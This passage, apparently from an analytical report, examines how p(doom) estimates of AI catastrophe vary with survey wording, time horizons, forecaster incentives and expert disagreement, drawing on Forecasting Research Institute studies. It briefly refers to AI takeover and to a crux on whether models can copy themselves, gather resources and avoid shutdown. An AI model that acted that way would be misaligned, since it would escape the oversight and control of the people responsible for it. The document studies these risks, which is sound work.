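Several researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. Some questions, though not the three in the table, asked participants to suppose that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective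 altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk a priority. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask what researchers think about existential risk.

Only 15% of those invited took part in the survey. If people like Dietterich tended to refuse, the answers are too high, but we can't tell from the results how many of them refused.

### Ten years or a century

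Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question barely changed the researchers' answers. They probably already had this century in mind, so leaving out a time limit may matter little when that limit would have been 100 years.

The time horizon matters much more when one person means a decade and another means a century. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was about 17 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. Hubinger's "over 10%" is also more pessimistic than it looks beside Bengio's 20% or Musk's, because the horizons differ. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 65% over a century.

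Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Yampolskiy's figure is higher, at 99.9%, but it covers a hundred years. A constant risk of 50% per decade would reach 99.9% in a century, so the two men could hold the same opinion.

### Whether people respond to the danger

A p(doom) also depends on what the forecaster expects governments, companies and researchers to do. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build at 15%, assuming that people will try to prevent it. When a reader asked about the chance if nobody tried, he raised it to about 50%. He thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90% likely if nobody ever tried. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies would want their products to work even if they had no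 concern for humanity.

Another participant in the same discussion gave a probability of over 95% if people's response turned out to be inadequate, but was reluctant to estimate how likely that was. Depending on that estimate, the overall rating could be almost anything. Suppose two people agree about the technology and both accept the 95%, but disagree about how likely people are to respond adequately. Suppose also that an adequate response would remove the danger entirely. If one person is 99% sure of an adequate response, their p(doom) is 0.01 × 95%, or about 1%. If the other gives it only a 10% chance, theirs is 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%.

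Some low ratings rest on confidence in people. The programmer known as 15, who founded the speech-generation site 15.ai, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was under 1% because humanity would always find ways to intervene. A reader who sees only "under 1%" could conclude that intervention is unnecessary, even though 15's estimate depends on it.

High ratings can also leave out how people would respond to the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a March 2026 Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median participant gave a 70% probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. But the question was about "unimpeded" AI development, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, so many of them presumably hoped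 that someone would intervene. The 89 participants had also chosen to attend and had just heard Soares argue his case. We can't tell from this survey how much of the gap between their 70% and the AI researchers' 5% came from the question's wording and how much from the audience.

### When powerful AI arrives

Any forecast with a deadline depends partly on when AI becomes dangerous. Two people who expect powerful AI eventually, and give it a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, would both forecast 20% if there were no deadline. But if one is 90% sure that it will arrive within ten years and the other is only 10% sure, their ten-year forecasts are 18% and 2%.

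When superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had to assume that AI as capable as humans, or similarly transformative, would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%. That was still below the 3% that experts in the tournament had given without that assumption. Disagreement about when such AI will arrive therefore seems to explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

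Estimates of timing have changed quickly. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

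All the dated ratings in the table of ten are older than these revisions. How much they should change depends on what each person already believed. Someone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving before their deadline can at most double their p(doom) by becoming certain that it will, while someone who gave it a 5% chance could multiply theirs by up to 20. Earlier arrival might also make the AI more dangerous, because researchers would have less time to make it safe, and that would raise even the ratings without a deadline.

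So far there is little sign that shorter timelines automatically raise such ratings. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet Grace and colleagues report that the medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed the same. In a related question about the long-run effects of such machines, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

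The dates also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the participants named the year by which the machines would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are very similar. A p(doom) based on such a date may therefore reflect the wording of the question.

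### Percentages and odds

The answer format had its largest effect in a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The participants then had to complete the phrase "1 in X", and their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

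The first answer is 600,000 times the second. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues cite this difference of nearly six orders of magnitude as a reason for caution about their own results.

Neither answer is very reliable. Someone asked for a percentage who thinks an event very unlikely may write 1% or 2%, because smaller numbers rarely come up in daily life. Someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents may look for an even more impressive number. The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the examples and the format, so the survey can't show which had the greater effect. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing this by giving people the rare examples as percentages, or by keeping the odds and using more common events.

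An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but it was a guess, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answers by a factor of 600. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which set out the institute's plans after the tournament, describes a more general problem, that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once someone asks them to think about the event.

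Asking people to divide points among outcomes doesn't always produce higher estimates for the worst ones than direct questions do. The AI researchers divided 100% among long-run effects ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, much as the experts in the Delphi study divided 100 points among levels of harm. The researchers' mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the 14 to 19% from the direct questions about extinction, even though they had to assume that the superior machines would exist. This is some evidence against the suspicion that dividing points inflated the Delphi study's figures, though the groups and scales were different.

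Very high ratings have a similar problem. The figures attributed to Yampolskiy run from 99.9% to 99.999999%. That small difference in percentage cuts humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between the two figures, so the extra nines can only reflect how strongly he feels.

Some ratings are not estimates. Public lists give Holden Karnofsky, the former head of a large philanthropic foundation, a p(doom) of 10–90%, but that is the range of views he considered reasonable. In the 2022 essay behind the figure, he considered what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the chance of a takeover was below 10% or above 90%.

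### Incentives and influence

Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that forecasts can win attention and improve reputations. One example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised the predictions that came true. A forecast of extinction carries even less risk for the forecaster, because nobody will be left to praise those who were right, and those who were wrong can say the danger is still to come.

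The suspicion most often falls on AI companies. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested to the BBC that some of the September 2026 warnings might reflect marketing pressures as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. But warnings also invite regulation, and Hubinger admitted in his that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, which is unlikely to attract investors.

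Almost anyone who gives a rating has a possible motive for it. LeCun runs an AI company and would benefit if the public worried less. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent years at an organization that exists because of the danger, which was Tyler's complaint in 2010. Since people at both ends of the range have something to gain, pointing out their motives doesn't show who is right. Better evidence would come from someone whose rating changed when their incentives changed and nothing else did. Hinton spoke more freely after leaving Google, but he may only have been saying what he already thought.

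Soares told an interviewer that he does not save for retirement. Doing this for publicity would be foolish, so it is some evidence that he believes his forecast, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

The influence of other people's opinions is easier to show, because Hinton has described how it changed his rating. In June 2024 he said that his own impression was a risk of more than 50%, and that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking into account what others thought. Either figure could answer "What is your p(doom)?", but public lists usually show only the lower one. Adjusting for others' views is sensible for someone who wants to be right, but it leads to double counting when published ratings are averaged, because the opinions Hinton deferred to also affect the average through his rating. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and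 added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Participants in the 2022 tournament may have been influenced more by what they read than by one another. The organizers gave them a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, perhaps because they hesitated to move far from the list. But superforecasters had the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so it can't have determined the answers. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Meetups may make people more worried about AI, or may attract people who are already worried.

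People with no public reputation as optimists or pessimists also give extreme ratings. Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey have no such reputation, yet one in ten respondents gave a probability of at least 25% to an extremely bad outcome, while the median was 5%. Journalists looking for a striking quotation will tend to choose people from the ends of the range, which makes the field look more divided than it is. Even so, the division is real. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions with the same deadline, and were paid for accuracy and persuasion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

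## How much disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and its 2023 follow-up gave people with opposing views of AI the same definitions and deadlines. This removed any confusion over what "doom" means, but the participants still disagreed widely.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in one of the subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first answered alone, then compared answers in online groups made up of only experts or only superforecasters, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work. Later stages brought the two groups together. *Results from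 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the incentives for persuasion favored explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so participants also predicted one another's answers.

These were the medians for AI:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
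| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough probability that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. It is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction through nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in outlook, but the gap was much wider for AI than for the other risks.

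Karger and colleagues think the failure to converge would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding could also arise without bias, since someone who thinks only a much more powerful AI would be dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

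Critics had simpler explanations. Some participants complained that discussion faded over the months. Others doubted that the experts included enough people who understood machine learning, or that superforecasters could absorb the case for AI risk while answering dozens of other questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its 2023 project partly to test these complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. To find the 11 members of the worried group, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and looked for people likely to give more than 10%. The gap between the groups is therefore partly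 a result of how the institute chose them, and doesn't show how divided specialists are in general.

The sceptics read material on AI risk beforehand and asked specialists questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's positions, then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the worried group spent 31.

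Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the beginning and again at the end:

| Group | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, at the beginning | 25% | 28.4% | 4% and 65% |
| Worried, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% and 55% |
| Sceptics, at the beginning | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% and 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% and 2% |

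At the beginning, the highest answer was 650 million times the lowest. By the end it was 550,000 times the lowest, though one sceptic's change only corrected a typing error. Dividing the participants into sceptics and a more worried group hides some of this variation. At the end, the highest answer among the sceptics (2%) was close to the lowest in the worried group (2.4%), but it was 20,000 times the lowest among the sceptics. In percentage points, however, the worried group's answers differed far more than the sceptics' did.

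The debate itself may have shifted forecasts even less than the medians suggest. Three of the six members of the worried group who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They could have learned this without the debate. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

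The gap narrowed but remained when the two groups considered a less extreme outcome. The median member of the worried group gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median sceptic gave 1%. The sceptics' belief that a few people would always survive therefore explains only part of the difference.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. To test this, they asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The two groups largely agreed that the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very difficult, and that the arguments for extinction risk are mostly theoretical. They also largely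 agreed on the case for worry, including the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

This is fairly good evidence against simple misunderstanding but weaker evidence against a deeper kind, since a person can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

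### Would the next few years settle it?

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree once they know what has happened. To test this, the participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. The organizers turned 33 of the ideas into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for about an hour's work. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their probability of an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what the probability had to be if it didn't.

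Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a worried participant who starts at 25%. She thinks some piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her present estimate must be the weighted average of the two:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Otherwise she would already know which way she was going to change her mind, and should change it today. A crux can't be scored by the average change in her estimate, because that is always zero. The score, called the value of information, is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

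H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.2442 at 25%, 0.1009 at 6.2% and 0.2642 at 29.7%. After the crux, the participant can expect an uncertainty of

0.2 × 0.1009 + 0.8 × 0.2642 = 0.2315

The crux removes 0.0127 of the original 0.2442, or about 5%. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove the full 0.2442. The organizers picked out each person's best question, and the median score for these was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Most questions scored far lower. Whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year made no difference to the median member of either group, and neither did whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed.

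Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates. The median sceptic would ignore that news, but would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster's probability of extinction reached 5%. Participants seem to have assumed that anything able to convince people whose judgment they trust would convince them too, and probably didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers.

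A question can be informative for both sides and still leave them equally far apart, so the organizers also scored how much each answer would narrow the gap. The best question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, show how it works:

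| Answer | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the two people's forecasts gives "yes" a probability of about 22%. Their expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%. A "yes" would widen the gap, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from the chance that nothing alarming happens and the worried participant becomes less worried.

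Differing expectations about any single short-term question therefore explain little of the disagreement. Several surprising events together might change participants' estimates much more, but nobody asked them about that. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no question could be expected to change a sceptic's mind by much.

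These conditional forecasts are also unstable. The organizers asked participants twice what probability they would give to an existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The worried group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Such incidents may be alarming but also likely to provoke a strong response, and people seem to disagree about which matters more.

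### Timing and habits of thought

There is some support for both remaining explanations, that the groups disagree about the longer term and that they disagree about much more than AI.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the worried group's median was 88%. But many sceptics expected the last few tasks, and physical work, to take much longer. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI and not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

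The organizers then asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the population and human well-being falling to a very low level.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' rows add up to more than 30% because the medians come from different people.)

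Over the whole period the groups nearly agree, which suggests that much of their dispute is about when AI will do serious harm, not whether it will. But their totals consist of different disasters, because the survey of outcomes by cause showed that the sceptics were thinking much more of misery than of extinction. And no one has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. The groups' estimates still differ for the period before 2100, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgent the problem is.

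The two groups disagreed about how likely very fast economic growth is, but agreeing on that would not settle what it implies about the risk of catastrophe. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups included people who expected a higher risk and people who expected a lower one. Some thought growth that fast would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

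The deepest disagreement Rosenberg and colleagues describe is about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and large mammals died out.

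One participant pointed out that the two groups multiply the probabilities of different events. A sceptic lists what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while a worried person lists what would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items with a 50% chance each, the sceptic gets a probability of extinction of 0.5^4, or about 6%. The worried person gets about 6% for survival, and so about 94% for extinction. Both calculations are correct, but the two people disagree about what happens by default, and a longer list makes each of them more confident.

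This account fits what the participants wrote, but the project did not measure attitudes to evidence separately or compare them with views on other subjects. The account partly describes what remained unexplained after the other explanations had failed. It also doesn't show which attitude is better. Long theoretical arguments and predictions that things will carry on as before both often turn out wrong.

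### Can accuracy pick a winner?

If one group were better at forecasting, outsiders could give its view of the distant future more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

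Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

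Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes an earlier experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same pattern between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Experts have been less wrong than superforecasters about AI progress, but more wrong about green technology. They expected direct air capture of carbon dioxide to reach 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

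The results on AI are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines and some reason to raise their estimates of risk, but they are much weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do. Someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win mathematics medals and still be wrong that it will kill people. The superforecasters' probability of extinction also stayed low even when they had to assume that human-level AI was coming.

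The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried than the rest, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the claim that the tournament's best forecasters dismissed AI risk, or the claim that they feared it. They also don't show that the two views are equally likely to be right, because the test was weak. Participants differed little in accuracy, and many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

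More questions will be answered in 2030, including most of the 2023 cruxes and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answers will better test who understands AI, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight success up to 2030 should carry when judging forecasts about 2100. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less.

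Even the outcome in 2100 may not settle which group was right. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the median expert gave it 97%. Survival would barely favor the superforecasters, because they rated it only 1.03 times as likely as the experts did. Extinction would favor the experts by a factor of eight.

### What the gap means for misuse

The main AI questions in both projects asked about catastrophe from any cause, so the answers give at most an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic misuse. For the median superforecaster, that bound is 2.13% by 2100. The bound is uncertain because the tournament asked about biological risks separately, and some participants may have counted an epidemic made with AI's help under those questions instead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the biological forecasts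 as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but accepts that they may be wrong.

The two groups of 2023 participants were also much closer on the risk of extinction from misuse than from AI acting by itself. Their cruxes differed too. One of the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% sure that a technology capable of killing everyone will exist by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.75% if so and 0.19% if not, while the worried group's median would be the same either way. Such a technology makes extinction easier whoever uses it, so this crux bears on misuse at least as much as on loss of control.

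Disagreements about misuse may also be easier to reduce, because more of them concern things researchers can measure soon. After the Active Site trial, for example, the biosecurity forecasters' answers moved closer together, though the trial may not have been the only reason. The sceptics and the worried group had no comparable experiment, and spent most of their eight weeks on arguments both sides already knew.

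## Should decisions rest on these numbers?

Well-informed people can still differ by a factor of more than 100 after weeks of argument, so a government may reasonably ask whether to use their estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say it should not, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting as research, and companies using forecasts for their own decisions, but they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, which a forecaster's unexplained 10% doesn't provide.

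### Three ways to justify a probability

One way a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is to point to past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. For human extinction through AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

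A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

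That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend with a record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record is very weak evidence of skill at judging tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With a common scoring rule based on logarithms, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

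However, this result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the cautious forecaster answers only questions about rare events, and gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events. If none of them happens, her forecasts look doubtful, because they implied only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of that outcome. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore expose someone who habitually inflates small risks. Researchers could write that many questions about rare cyberattacks or terrorist plots, but not about human extinction.

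### How misuse and loss of control compare

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about existential risk as a whole. Their three tests give different results for misuse and loss of control:

| Test | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many cybercrimes and some terrorist plots, but no catastrophe involving AI | Laboratory experiments and minor incidents |
| Causal model | Separate steps, some of which researchers can measure | Separate steps, nearly all estimated by judgment |
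| Record of accuracy | Forecasts of crime losses and rare attacks | Forecasts of AI's abilities, which are only indirectly relevant |

Estimates of ransomware losses do reasonably well on all three tests. Righetti's model of deliberate epidemics does less well, because it has no past case to start from and relies on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack. An estimate of extinction through misuse does almost as badly as one of extinction through loss of control. Misuse estimates therefore have less of an advantage over loss-of-control estimates as the severity threshold rises.

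Estimates of the risk from loss of control lack a tested link between what researchers can measure and the final outcome. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with the early months of COVID-19, when epidemiologists put hospital admissions into their models and could check the results against deaths. AI researchers know that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave more widely, but they have no tested way to turn that finding into a probability of extinction.

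The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and argues that p(doom) can't be wrong, because a forecast of 30% is compatible with either outcome. The same is true of a single forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes thousands of them, which can be checked against how often it rained. The argument is weaker against confident forecasts with a deadline. If humanity is still here in 2036, Soares, who forecast "more than 50%" within ten years, will have given that outcome at most about half the probability that someone with a forecast near zero did. That would be some evidence against Soares's forecast, though it wouldn't prove it wrong.

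### The case for stating a number anyway

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends its forecasts in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He points out that politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, though they seldom say how large they think it is. Published forecasts give them an estimate to disagree with. A critic can say she is much less worried than the experts and explain what they have missed.

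Any decision about a safeguard also implies something about the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. It pays for itself if

probability × 0.5 × $100 billion > $1 billion

which means a probability above 2% a year. A government that looks only at these costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the probability were below 2%. But the decision doesn't require a precise estimate, since someone who thinks the probability is 5% and someone who thinks it is 30% should both accept the safeguard.

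Karger compares forecasts of existential risk with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison supports tracking opinions over time, but it doesn't show that the opinions are accurate, because economists can soon check inflation forecasts against actual inflation and can't do the same for existential risk. He concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that his own figures could be too high or too low. He also accepts that officials find it hard to act on a number from a group of strangers without an explanation of how the outcome might happen.

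Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers even make disagreements clearer. They cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. Still, this difference in what they mean by "optimist" came to light only because Khan gave a number.

### The record of terrorism forecasts

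Forecasts of terrorism are a partial check on forecasts of AI misuse, because they also concern deliberate attacks with few precedents, and some are old enough to compare with what happened. The best known come from US senator Richard Lugar's survey of 85 security specialists. Righetti, like many others, writes that these specialists gave a 50% likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

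Nobody asked them that question. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked about four kinds of attack separately:

| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion in an attack by anyone, anywhere | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
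| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| A radioactive "dirty bomb" that affects a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar then wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He didn't explain how he had reached these figures. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that no combination of the averages or medians produces them. One calculation comes close, though. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the medians would give

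1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 48%, over five years

1 − 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 67%, over ten years

Lugar himself warned against this calculation because the attacks are not independent. Someone who accepted all four five-year medians could, without contradiction, put the combined risk anywhere from 25% to 60%.

Later writers mostly dropped his cautions, and an appendix by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collects examples. A headline from the environmental foundation Bellona gave a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, but the 70% covered all four kinds of attack, and the survey's nuclear question included attacks by governments. A blog post from the Homeland Security Digital Library reported that the likelihood of an attack had increased by 30 to 40%, when 30 to 40% was the likelihood itself.

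Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack had happened by 2024, and they judge the experts' predictions poor. A government's use of chemical weapons in a war would not count as one of these attacks. But the absence of attacks is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because if the attacks were independent, the medians implied about a 33% chance of a decade without any of them, and the means about 20%. The four respondents who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong, but the typical respondent may not have been far off. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update the experts' answers given the absence of attacks. The mean for a nuclear attack within ten years fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

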